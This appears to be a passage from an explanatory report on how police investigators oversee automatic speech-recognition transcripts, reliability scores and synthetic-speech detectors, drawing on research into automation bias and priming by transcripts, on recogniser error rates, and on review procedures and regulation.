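The mistakes that remained at strict settings were harder for people to see as well. This isn't automation bias, because the reviewers never saw what the software had decided. The same might be true of speech. A wrong word in a transcript that deserves a high score may sound much like what the speaker said, so an investigator who plays the passage could mishear it too.

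But stricter settings also leave far fewer mistakes to catch. Suppose the software compares a million pairs of different people. If it wrongly matches one pair in 1,000, reviewers judge 1,000 false matches and accept roughly 90. If it wrongly matches one in 100,000, they judge ten and accept about two. These estimates are rough, and probably too high because the researchers chose the hardest pairs at each setting. Reviewers accept a larger share of the false matches they see at the stricter setting, but far fewer false matches get past both the software and the reviewers.

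### When a score leaves a team worse off

The last step of the argument doesn't necessarily follow. Investigators can check less where a score is wrongly high and still find more errors overall by moving their effort to places where errors are more common. Whether they find more depends on how much they would have checked without a score.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 transcripts contain a serious error. The software gives 200 transcripts a low score, including 70 of the 100 with errors. The other 30 wrongly get high scores. For the table, suppose also that anyone who plays a recording notices the error in its transcript.

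| | Errors found, of 100 | Found among the 30 with wrongly high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Time for 300 recordings, no score | 30 | 9 |
| Time for 300 recordings, low scores first | 74 | 4 |
| Time for all 1,000, no score | 100 | 30 |
| Time for all 1,000, but only low scores played | 70 | 0 |

A team with a large backlog finds more than twice as many errors with the score, although it finds fewer of the errors that were wrongly given high scores. A team that could have played everything is worse off if it stops early because of the score. With these figures, a team that would have played more than 70 percent of the collection without the score does worse by playing only the low-scored recordings.

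The flight simulator resembled the small case because students without the aid could watch every gauge, just as an officer can replay all of a single police interview. Months of audio from a car are more like the backlog. The argument against using scores is therefore much stronger when the aim is to save time on an interview than when it is to search a huge collection.

The seriousness of the errors matters too. In the simulator, students gave about 11 more right responses on the events the aid prompted correctly and about six fewer on the events it got wrong. If each event the aid got wrong had mattered twice as much as an ordinary one, the students would have been better off without it. Errors in an investigation may well matter this much, since the recogniser may invent fluent text with a high score for the whispered conversations that matter most.

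The aid was wrong on 12 percent of events. If the students had behaved the same way with a less accurate aid that made both types of mistake equally often, it would have stopped helping once it was wrong on about 20 percent. This is a rough estimate, because they would probably have trusted a worse aid less. But some of the predictors of transcription errors are wrong more than 20 percent of the time on difficult recordings.

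All this evidence comes from gauges, fingerprints, photographs and written statements, so applying it to audio is an inference. A mock search would test it more directly. Researchers could give detectives the same recordings and show one group the real scores, another random scores and a third no scores. They could count the relevant remarks each group found and measure how long people spent on excerpts with high scores. If 80 percent of detectives found a certain remark without a score and 70 percent found it beside a wrongly high one, the researchers would need about 300 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. They would need fewer if each search contained several hidden remarks. A similar experiment could show examiners the same voice with a detector's verdict of "real", a verdict of "synthetic", or none.

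### People who reject good advice

Both over-trust and under-trust have contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents involving American Patriot missiles in 2003, which killed three people. The missiles' automatic systems failed to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles, and the operators' established practice was to leave decisions to the automatic settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives an example of under-trust. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as a civilian aircraft.

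The experiment with the fictitious lie detector also showed under-trust. The more confident the detector's verdict that a statement was a lie, the further people moved away from it. This is partly due to the scale. If the detector gives a 45 on a scale that ends at 50, people have little room to be harsher and a lot of room to be milder. But the scale also ends just beyond confident verdicts that a statement is true, and for those verdicts the size of people's moves didn't increase with confidence. People therefore seem to have been especially reluctant to accept confident accusations.

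This reluctance made their judgements worse. Loconte and colleagues measured the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a more favourable rating than a randomly chosen lie. It was 0.90 for the better detector alone and 0.76 for the people who used it. They also cite an earlier study by Kleinberg and Verschuere in which real software classified 69 percent of statements correctly, but accuracy fell to about chance when people could adjust or overrule its verdicts.

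These results are strong evidence against the idea that people always follow machines, but they don't show that police should accept a confident lie detector. The 89 percent accuracy figure was invented, and Loconte and colleagues note that real programs vary from 60 to 90 percent and often do badly on new types of statement. The participants also had no incentive to be right, and those who thought they were better than the detector tended to deviate more from its judgments.

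Reluctance to accuse someone may reduce investigators' trust in synthetic speech detectors more than their trust in reliability scores. A verdict that a voicemail is fake can imply that a witness fabricated evidence, and an investigator who knows the witness may not want to believe it. A score of 0.3 for a noisy recording does not imply that anyone did wrong, and a tired investigator may even welcome it as a reason to skip a difficult recording.

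In a study by von Schenk and colleagues, which Loconte and colleagues describe, people who chose to see a lie detector's predictions were more likely to follow its accusations than people who saw them automatically. If investigators have to click to see a score, the ones who click may be those who trust it most.

### Experts, cadets and the public

Much of the research on automation bias uses people who have little reason to try hard. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed experiments in which people used advice from AI to interpret data. Nine found automation bias and four didn't. In five of the nine, paid online workers did tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Of the studies in which experts did tasks similar to their own work, three found much weaker evidence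 of bias and four found none. The exact counts are uncertain because the review's groups don't quite add up to its totals. Studies of experts are also often too small to detect a modest effect. But the pattern is plausible, because experts can judge a case without the AI and have a stake in the result.

Investigators know their case and have often listened to similar recordings, but few have experience predicting where a recogniser fails. Ziadeh and Knoche warn that searching text, images or video is tiring, and that tired users may look only at what the AI has highlighted. Weeks of listening to poor audio would probably have the same effect.

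Experience with AI seems to make a modest difference to how often people change their answers after receiving its advice. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. An AI or a human analyst then gave them advice that was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most.

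The paper takes this as evidence that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean more over-trust. In practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, the average participant got 2.65 of five aircraft right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice.

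Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey.

| | West Point cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Trials in which people changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice | 8% | 18% |
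| Trials counted as rejecting right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row covers only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice results. The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice, which suggests that over-trust isn't a fixed human trait. Training may explain the difference, as Kahn and colleagues think, but so may greater experience of AI, since the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

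The last row may overstate under-trust, which appears widespread in both groups. According to the paper, the row counts only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. However, the 1,592 trials reported for the public almost exactly match the number of easier trials in which the public received any AI advice. If the count also includes trials in which the advice agreed with the first answer, people who were right from the start and kept their answer may have been counted as rejecting right advice.

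The experiment also couldn't test errors of omission, because participants either received advice or had no chance to change their answer. The cadets' results are encouraging about how trained investigators might handle a wrong flag, but they don't show whether training would make investigators play a recording that the software hadn't flagged.

### Miscalibrated confidence and warnings about it

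A miscalibrated score makes people rely on the wrong source only when it changes their decision. Suppose an investigator hears a doubtful word correctly 80 percent of the time and accepts the recogniser's version whenever its confidence score is above 80 percent.

| Recogniser's stated confidence | Its true accuracy | What the investigator does | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | Accepts the recogniser's word | 5 points |
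| 70% | 90% | Uses her own word | 10 points |
| 98% | 90% | Accepts the recogniser's word | None |

Overconfidence causes over-trust in the first row, and underconfidence causes under-trust in the second. In the third row the score is too high, but the recogniser is still the better choice. The rule for the loss is:

accuracy lost = difference between the person's accuracy and the machine's true accuracy, if the stated confidence leads to the worse choice; otherwise 0

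People also need to know their own accuracy to make the better choice. An investigator who thinks she is right 99 percent of the time would reject the recogniser's word in all three rows, mistakenly in the second and third. People who overrated themselves in the lie detector experiment had a similar problem.

A vague warning that the recogniser is overconfident could therefore do harm. If the investigator responds by taking 30 points off every score, she correctly rejects the word in the first row. But she also reads the 98 percent as 68 percent and rejects a word that is right 90 percent of the time. A warning that gives measured accuracy, such as "words marked 0.9 were right 75 percent of the time in our car recordings", would be more useful. Correcting the score would be better, because investigators would have nothing to remember or calculate.

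Some groups may respond more to information about reliability than others. In the aircraft experiment, participants were told that their adviser had either undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials with a well-tested adviser and 4.6 percent with one still being tested. For the matched members of the public, the rates were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. However, both groups read a sentence about the adviser in general, and a score for each recording might affect them differently.

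Warning people about automation bias may prevent only some of the errors it causes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also compared two-person crews with people working alone, and trained some participants to recognise automation bias and the errors that result. The training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, and crews made both kinds as often as individuals did. A likely reason is that people remember their training when they see a wrong prompt, but have nothing to remind them of it when no prompt appears. If so, a training course could help investigators question a detector that calls a voice synthetic, but would do little to make them check a transcript with a wrongly high score.

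Telling people they will have to answer for their decisions may not be enough either. Mosier and colleagues made some of the professional pilots in their study accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. They may have been more careful to begin with, so a police force can't expect the same result from adding a signature box to a form.

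## Keeping the human check independent of the machine

Investigators who play a recording to check its transcript may miss a mistake if they have already read the text. When speech is indistinct, a listener who has read a suggested wording often hears it and feels sure that she heard it for herself. Because of this effect, called priming, a person's check on a transcript is independent only if the person listens before reading it.

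### Hearing the words on the page

In 1994 David Bain, a young New Zealander, rang the emergency services to report that he had found his family murdered. The call contains four seconds of heavy breathing, which nobody mentioned at the trial where he was convicted. Before a retrial in 2009, a police officer helping to digitise the recording thought he heard "I shot the prick" in the breathing. Phonetics experts for both sides agreed that he was wrong. The court kept the four seconds from the jury, which acquitted Bain.

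Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, played 15 seconds of the call to 50 students in three steps. The students first listened without any suggestion. They then read that some people hear a particular phrase in the breathing, listened again, and judged whether the caller might have said it. Finally, they did the same with a different phrase. Half the students got "I shot the prick" first and "I can't breathe" second, and the other half got them in the opposite order.

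No student heard "I shot the prick" unprompted. After reading it, about half of each group accepted it, and most of those who did said they were confident. In the group that read it first, all but one of those who accepted it changed their minds after reading the second phrase. The number of students who heard no words fell from 19 to seven after the first suggestion. "I can't breathe" is more plausible, and about a third heard it unprompted, but it may also be wrong.

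When students read "I can't breathe" first, 84 percent accepted it, but only 68 percent did if they had already read the false phrase. They only had to agree that the caller "might have said" it, which a listener can do without believing it. Still, the result is a concern for courts that give jurors two rival transcripts and expect them to choose the better one.

Helen Fraser, a linguist who specialises in such recordings, had earlier tested a phrase she made up. In Fraser (2018), *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there*, 76 people transcribed a minute of covert audio from an Australian murder trial. She then asked 37 of them to find the words "Adelaide bank account", which roughly fit some of the syllables. The other 39 looked for "at the start we made a pact", a phrase from a detective's transcript that had played a crucial role in the conviction. Earlier research had found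 the detective's version wrong, but too late to affect the verdict.

| | "Adelaide bank account" (made up) | "At the start we made a pact" (detective) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the phrase before anyone suggested it | 1% | 0% |
| Said they heard it in the expected place, after the suggestion | 100% | about 30% |
| Wrote it in a second transcript, among those who made one | 80% | 23% |

People who are asked to find a phrase may assume that it is there. That assumption can't fully explain the results, because most people failed to find the detective's phrase. The made-up phrase was more persuasive because it fitted the sound better. A quarter of the listeners had already written "bank account" unprompted. A recogniser also outputs words that fit the sound, so its mistakes probably resemble Fraser's made-up phrase more than the detective's.

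One false phrase can also change what people hear elsewhere in a recording. In a different part of the recording, 3 percent of listeners at first wrote "bank", but 37 percent of those who had listened for "Adelaide bank account" wrote it. An investigator who reads one wrong name in a transcript may start to hear a whole conversation about that person.

Knowing about the case has a similar effect. In three studies reported in *Confirmation Bias for Degraded Forensic Audio Evidence*, Giroux (2022) asked people to write down innocuous statements. Those who thought they were hearing criminal suspects wrote more incriminating versions than those who knew nothing, and those who had read an incriminating transcript wrote more still. The recordings in that comparison ranged from clear to moderately degraded. Fraser and Stevenson (2014) studied the two influences together in *The power and persistence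 of contextual priming*, using a poor recording and the police transcript from a murder case. Fraser and Kinoshita cite that work as evidence that a transcript influences listeners especially strongly when they also know the story of the crime, as detectives always do.

Courts rely partly on instructions to jurors. Australian judges tell them to treat the transcript only as an aid and to trust their own ears. When Giroux tested the Canadian equivalent, the instructions reduced incriminating mistakes if people heard the recordings straight after reading the transcripts, but made no difference if they heard them a week later. This matters for police because an officer in London may check an interview transcript months after somebody first read it. Evidence against the transcript may not help much either. In *Interpretation of a Crisis Call*, Fraser, Stevenson and Marks (2011) gradually revealed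 the evidence in the Bain case to 190 people. Many who had come to hear the false phrase still heard it after learning it was wrong.

Cleaning up the sound can make priming worse. A 2016 film about the murder of JonBenét Ramsey played an "enhanced" version of an emergency call and showed four phrases that the enhancement had supposedly uncovered. Fraser (2019), in *'Enhancing' forensic audio can mislead juries in criminal trials*, describes an experiment in which 78 people heard either the original or the enhanced sound. None heard the phrases unprompted, and most didn't hear speech at all. The noise was probably somebody typing. After reading the transcript, nearly half heard at least one phrase, and those who listened to the enhanced version accepted more phrases, with more confidence. A high reliability score beside a wrong transcript might have the same effect, since it also gives the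 listener a reason to believe the text. This is a guess, but an experiment could easily test it.

### Recognisers on indistinct recordings

The harm done by priming depends on how much false text a recogniser shows listeners. Loakes, in *Automatic speech recognition and the transcription of indistinct forensic audio* (2024), tested eight commercial systems on 44 seconds of a band rehearsal, with four speakers at different distances from a phone. One of the speakers confirmed the correct transcript, which has 116 words. The table shows some of the results.

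| System and date of test | Words produced | Correct | Wrong | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, March 2023 | 21 | 21 | 0 | 82% |
| Whisper, June 2023 | 80 | 58 | 22 | 50% |
| Whisper, August 2023 | 96 | 55 | 41 | 53% |
| Descript, August 2023 | 59 | 31 | 28 | 73% |
| Amazon Transcribe | 29 | 11 | 18 | 91% |
| Google Cloud | 0 | 0 | 0 | No result |

The March test of Whisper had a much higher word error rate than the other two tests, but it was the safest for someone who will listen to the recording afterwards because it produced no false words. The August test had nearly the same word error rate as the June test but almost twice as many false words. A police force that wants a text for listeners to check should therefore count false words as well as measure the overall error rate.

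Some of the false words made sense. A musician asked, "What about another big drum fill?", and one of the August tests transcribed this as "What about not being comfortable with my weight?" Google's system rejected the file. Sonix, another of the eight, returned a transcript with a warning that its accuracy might be low. The transcript turned a question about a hand signal into a remark about "the High Court".

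These results are from 2023 and are based on less than a minute of audio. Newer recognisers handle added noise much better, though WhisperX still had a 32 percent error rate on body-worn camera audio in the test described earlier.

Loakes had used the same recording in an earlier paper, *Does Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) Have a Role in the Transcription* (2022), which also tested forced alignment. A forced aligner takes an existing transcript and estimates when each word occurs in the recording. It treats the transcript as correct, so it assigns a time to every word, and in this test it matched words to drumming and laughter. Some transcript viewers use these timings to highlight each word as the audio plays. An investigator could easily mistake the moving highlight for confirmation that the transcript is right, but it would move in much the same way over a false one.

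### Recognisers on police interviews

Speech recognisers are much better suited to interviews. In *Incorporating automatic speech recognition methods into the transcription of police-suspect interviews* (2023), Harrington tested Amazon, Google and Rev on speakers with a standard southern English accent and speakers from West Yorkshire. Amazon did best, with word error rates for the southern speakers of 13.9 percent in studio sound and 15.4 percent with added noise. The worst result was Rev's 42.5 percent, for noisy West Yorkshire speech. Accent didn't significantly predict the error rate, but the recognisers made more potentially damaging errors with the West Yorkshire speakers. Harrington concluded that an automatic first draft could be viable if a person corrects it.

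The person checking the transcript needs to know which errors to expect. In *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley used a version of Whisper that aims to keep every word. They transcribed interviews with 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester, all speakers of Punjabi English. The overall error rate was 10.3 percent. About 60 percent of the errors were substitutions, and 32.4 percent of the substitutions changed the meaning but made sense in context. Most of these dangerous substitutions also sounded like the word the speaker had used.

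In an hour of talk, or about 9,000 words, the number of dangerous substitutions would be roughly:

9,000 × 0.103 × 0.60 × 0.324 = 180

Even a careful reader can't find these errors without listening to the audio. The estimate leaves out missing words. It also comes from files that the researchers had edited to contain one voice each, so the results would probably be worse for an interview in which people talk over each other.

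### How good the human check is

Harrington's group at York asked people to correct an automatic transcript while they listened to the recording. At one point the speaker said "But yeah, no", which the recogniser transcribed as "Yeah I know", turning a denial into an admission. Harrington told the House of Lords committee that only 40 percent of the participants corrected this error. The participants knew they were looking for errors, but an officer signing off a summary may not be looking for any.

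A second reader helps with an error like that one. If two people work separately, the chance that neither corrects it is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent. More generally:

chance that nobody corrects an error = (share of people who miss it)ⁿ

where n is the number of people who check. With three people, the chance falls to 22 percent. But if a false phrase convinces everybody who reads it, as "Adelaide bank account" did, the share is 1, and 1 to any power is still 1. Ten people who have read the phrase then protect no better than one, while a single listener who hasn't read it would almost certainly write something else.

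Teams don't necessarily do better than individuals. In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), groups of people corrected live captions together. They reduced the word error rate from 9.3 to 6.2 percent on average, removing a third of the errors. The best group removed 44 percent and the worst 20 percent. Sixteen participants complained of clashes with other people's edits, and 15 had trouble following the video after stopping to correct something. Police can pause a recording, so they should do better. Still, the groups removed a smaller share of the errors than the individual German speakers did in the underlining experiment, although the two tasks differed in many ways.

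People who transcribe from scratch also get a lot wrong. Loakes reports that when 40 people transcribed part of the band rehearsal, the best 11 got between 50 and 62 percent of it right. If that part was as hard as the rest, Whisper's best result, 50 percent, was about level with the lowest of those 11. Loakes considers a half-correct transcript unusable in court, and by that standard most of the human transcripts were unusable too.

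A human transcript is a useful check on the machine's because the two tend to have errors in different places. If a listener who hasn't seen the automatic transcript writes "Sutton" where the recogniser also produced "Sutton", the word is probably right. Her agreement would be much weaker evidence if she had read the automatic transcript first.

Records that police staff make without a speech recogniser are not neutral either. Harrington's 2023 paper describes research by Haworth on the clerks who write up police interviews in England and Wales. The clerks summarise much of what people say, and 89 percent of their references to the interviewee were terms such as "defendant" or "offender", though the person had not necessarily been charged at that stage. When a suspect didn't answer a question, one clerk wrote "no response", another "no audible reply", and a third "defendant remained silent".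 An automatic transcript would leave a gap there. The listener should therefore be independent of the case as well as the machine.

### Sign-off that isn't a check

Australian courts have several safeguards against false transcripts. Lawyers for both sides review the police version and negotiate changes, and if they can't agree, the judge may listen to the recording. Fraser and Kinoshita point out that they all normally read the transcript before or while they listen. The three approvals are therefore not independent checks, because each depends on the detective's first impression. The experiment tested students, so it is an inference that lawyers and judges are as easy to prime. But lawyers and judges also know the accusation, which the students didn't, and this may make them easier to prime.

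An officer who signs a report that software drafted from his body-worn camera is in a similar position. He was there, so he can check the draft against his memory, but only if he recalls the event before he reads. If he reads first, he may accept a fluent sentence that fits what usually happens in such incidents. Because his signature shows only that he was willing to approve the draft, he could also save a few lines in his own words before the software shows him anything, which would give a supervisor something to compare with the draft.

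### Four ways to organise a review

Before opening the transcript, the investigator plays the excerpt and notes whether there is speech, how many people are talking and which words she is sure of.

All the participants in both of Fraser's priming experiments listened in this way first, and the transcripts still swayed many of them. Listening first mainly gives people a chance to discover how little they can hear without help, which jurors never get. In Fraser's covert recording, 93 percent of listeners wrote the word "money" in one passage but disagreed widely about the words around it. This suggests that "money" may be safe to rely on and the rest isn't.

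Playing a one-minute excerpt once takes a minute, so this check suits triage. It doesn't work for passages that the investigator found by keyword, because she already expects to hear the word. If she searched for "Sutton", she may hear "certain" as "Sutton". If much depends on the passage, a colleague who doesn't know the search word should listen to it.

**The listener records her judgement before she sees the automatic transcript or its reliability score.** The software saves and locks what she wrote, then shows her the transcript, and then the score. She can revise her version, but the first one stays in the file.

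The Bain experiment shows why the lock matters. In the group that read the false phrase first, 36 percent had heard "I can't breathe" unprompted, but only 16 percent still heard it after reading the false phrase. Without a record of what they heard before the prompt, nobody could have known that their answers had changed. A supervisor who sees such a change can send the passage to a new listener. The reason for showing the score last is more speculative. A listener who sees 0.95 beside a transcript may abandon her own correct version, and one who sees 0.3 may not try very hard.

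Researchers take about four to five times the length of a clear recording to transcribe it, and Rhodes estimates that indistinct audio takes 60 to 100 times its length.

| | One minute of clear speech | One minute of indistinct speech |
|---|---|---|
| Play it once and make a short note | 1–2 minutes | 1–2 minutes |
| Write a full version before reading | 4–5 minutes | 1–1.7 hours |
| Have two people do so separately | 8–10 minutes | 2–3.3 hours |

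At these rates, nobody could process a whole collection this way. But the key sentence may last only ten seconds, and a full version of ten indistinct seconds would take 10 to 17 minutes. This design therefore suits short passages that police intend to rely on, for example to justify a search or ask prosecutors about charges.

A second listener from outside the case should review the audio without seeing the transcript, the score or the first listener's notes. The two listeners then compare their versions and mark the words on which they differ.

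Experts already use a second transcriber where possible, but an international survey cited by Harrington found that they do so in different ways. Some have one person write a draft and another check it, while others have both write separate versions. Separate versions cost more, but the evidence on priming clearly favours them, because a person who checks a colleague's draft has already read a suggestion of what was said.

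Two fresh listeners can make the same mistake. A quarter of Fraser's participants wrote "bank account" unprompted, so if it was a mishearing, two people chosen at random would both have made it about 6 percent of the time. An outsider may also miss a nickname that the detective would rightly recognise. Experts deal with this by taking relevant facts about the case into account after several drafts. Police could likewise give the listener names at that stage, including a few unrelated to the case to see whether the listener hears those too.

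The second listener should check any disputed or incriminating passage that may reach a court. Harrington argues that this has to happen before the trial, because jurors who depend on a transcript to understand a recording can't also judge whether the transcript is right.

**Plant known errors.** A supervisor makes a copy of a transcript, changes some correct words, and gives it to a reviewer who knows that such tests happen but not where. The share of planted errors that the reviewer finds gives an estimate of how many real ones remain:

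estimated real errors = real errors found ÷ share of planted errors found

Suppose a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60 percent, and 30 real ones. At that rate, the transcript probably contained about 50 real errors, so about 20 remain. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 percent, which would leave between 7 and 53 real errors. A force should combine the results of many transcripts before drawing conclusions about its reviewers.

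The planted errors also have to be as hard to find as the real ones. Harrington describes a conversation recorded in a noisy pub in which a recogniser turned "onion bhaji" into "Nicki Minaj". Anyone who reads the transcript will notice that error, so a planted error should be one that the reviewer can catch only by listening to the audio, such as "I know" for "no". The 32.4 percent of substitutions that Harrington and colleagues consider most harmful would be a good source of examples.

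The case for planting errors in police transcripts rests on this reasoning more than on experiments. The method suits long interviews with clear sound, where people can agree on the correct words, and it measures how well a team works rather than whether one sentence is right. A planted confession could also end up in the case file, so the supervisor has to work on a separate copy, and the reviewer shouldn't be somebody who will later listen to the same recording for evidence.

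An examiner can also write down whether a voice sounds machine-generated, and why, before seeing the result from a synthetic speech detector. But her independent opinion is worth little if she can't tell synthetic speech from real speech. Before police count her opinion as a check, they should measure how often she is right about voices whose origin they know, in recordings as poor as those in the case.

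### What a review record should contain

Someone who questions the review a year later must be able to reconstruct what the software produced and what people did with it. The table shows an invented record for one minute of the car recording.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Recording and excerpt | Car device, Tuesday, 21:14:00 to 21:15:00, original WAV file |
| Recogniser and predictor | Name, version and settings of each, date run |
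| Automatic text, unedited | "tell Mark to take the van to Sutton on Friday" |
| Reliability score and what it predicts | 0.62, predicted agreement of words |
| Threshold and its effect | 0.50, so the excerpt went to a listener |
| First listener | Officer A, on the case, played twice before reading |
| First version, locked | "tell Mark [unclear] the van [unclear] Friday" |
| Version after reading | "tell Mark to take the van to Sutton on Friday" |
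| Second listener | Officer B, not on the case, had seen no text or score |
| Second version | "tell Mark to take the van, certain, on Friday" |
| Result | "Sutton" disputed, sent to an examiner |
| Not played | 21:15:00 to 22:40:00, all scores below 0.50 |

The version and the file type need their own entries because small changes in either can alter the text. Loakes ran Whisper on the same sound as a WAV file, which is normally uncompressed, and as an MP3, which is compressed. In June 2023 the word error rate was 50 percent for the WAV and 57.6 percent for the MP3. By August the MP3 did slightly better than the WAV. Rerunning a recording with an updated program may therefore produce different words from the ones the officer read, so the police have to save the text itself.

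The record should also list the excerpts nobody played, with the reasons. Otherwise, a later reader can't tell whether somebody heard an excerpt and found it irrelevant or nobody played it because the software ranked it low. Police also need the unplayed material for the sampling and disclosure described earlier.

Finally, the file should contain a test of the software on recordings like those in the case. Results on clear audio can be very misleading. The August 2023 version of Descript made no errors on 25 words that a woman spoke clearly into a phone, but had an error rate of 73 percent on the recording of the band. Even a test on similar speakers may hide large differences between them. Loakes describes a study by Harrington and Hughes of 99 speakers with the same accent, for whom Amazon's error rate ranged from 11 to 33 percent. A force that tested its recogniser on two or three officers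 reading in a parked car would learn little about how it will perform on a particular suspect.

### Rules on human oversight

The EU's AI Act treats some police software as high-risk, including systems that police intend to use to evaluate the reliability of evidence while investigating or prosecuting crimes (Annex III, point 6). A synthetic speech detector fits this description well if police use it to decide whether a voicemail is genuine.

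A triage score is harder to classify. The recording is potential evidence and the score is called a "reliability" score, but it predicts the accuracy of the recogniser's text. The Act also exempts systems that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment, if they pose no significant risk and don't materially influence the outcome. A developer could reasonably claim this exemption for a score that only sets the order in which people listen to all the recordings. The claim is much weaker if nobody plays the recordings with low scores, because the score then determines what evidence the police have. The classification may therefore depend on the threshold and the staffing as much as on the program.

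Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding the system's limits, staying aware of automation bias, interpreting the output correctly and overriding it. The article doesn't prescribe an order of review, so a screen that shows the transcript, the score and an "approve" button might comply under a lenient reading. The article requires separate confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, with exceptions for police. The Act also requires users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, a minimum that is too short for a case that reaches trial after two years. The EU has postponed the duties for Annex III systems to December 2027.

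In August 2025, the US federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence for comment. The rule, which is not in force, would hold machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness to the standard that Rule 702 sets for experts. It would concern what a party puts before the court, so it could cover an automatic transcript that a prosecutor wants to use as proof, but probably not a score that only determined which calls a detective played.

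The UK Forensic Science Regulator's statutory code of practice requires validated methods, competence tests, checks on casework and precautions against cognitive bias. When Harrington gave her evidence, speech and audio analysis was outside the code's compulsory scope, so experts could submit a transcript to a court without proving that their methods worked. She recommends that experts follow the code voluntarily. But most police transcribers aren't experts, and she knew of no national guidance for those who work on poor recordings. Some can already produce an automatic transcript with one click in their force's evidence storage system, and they will then have read it before they listen.
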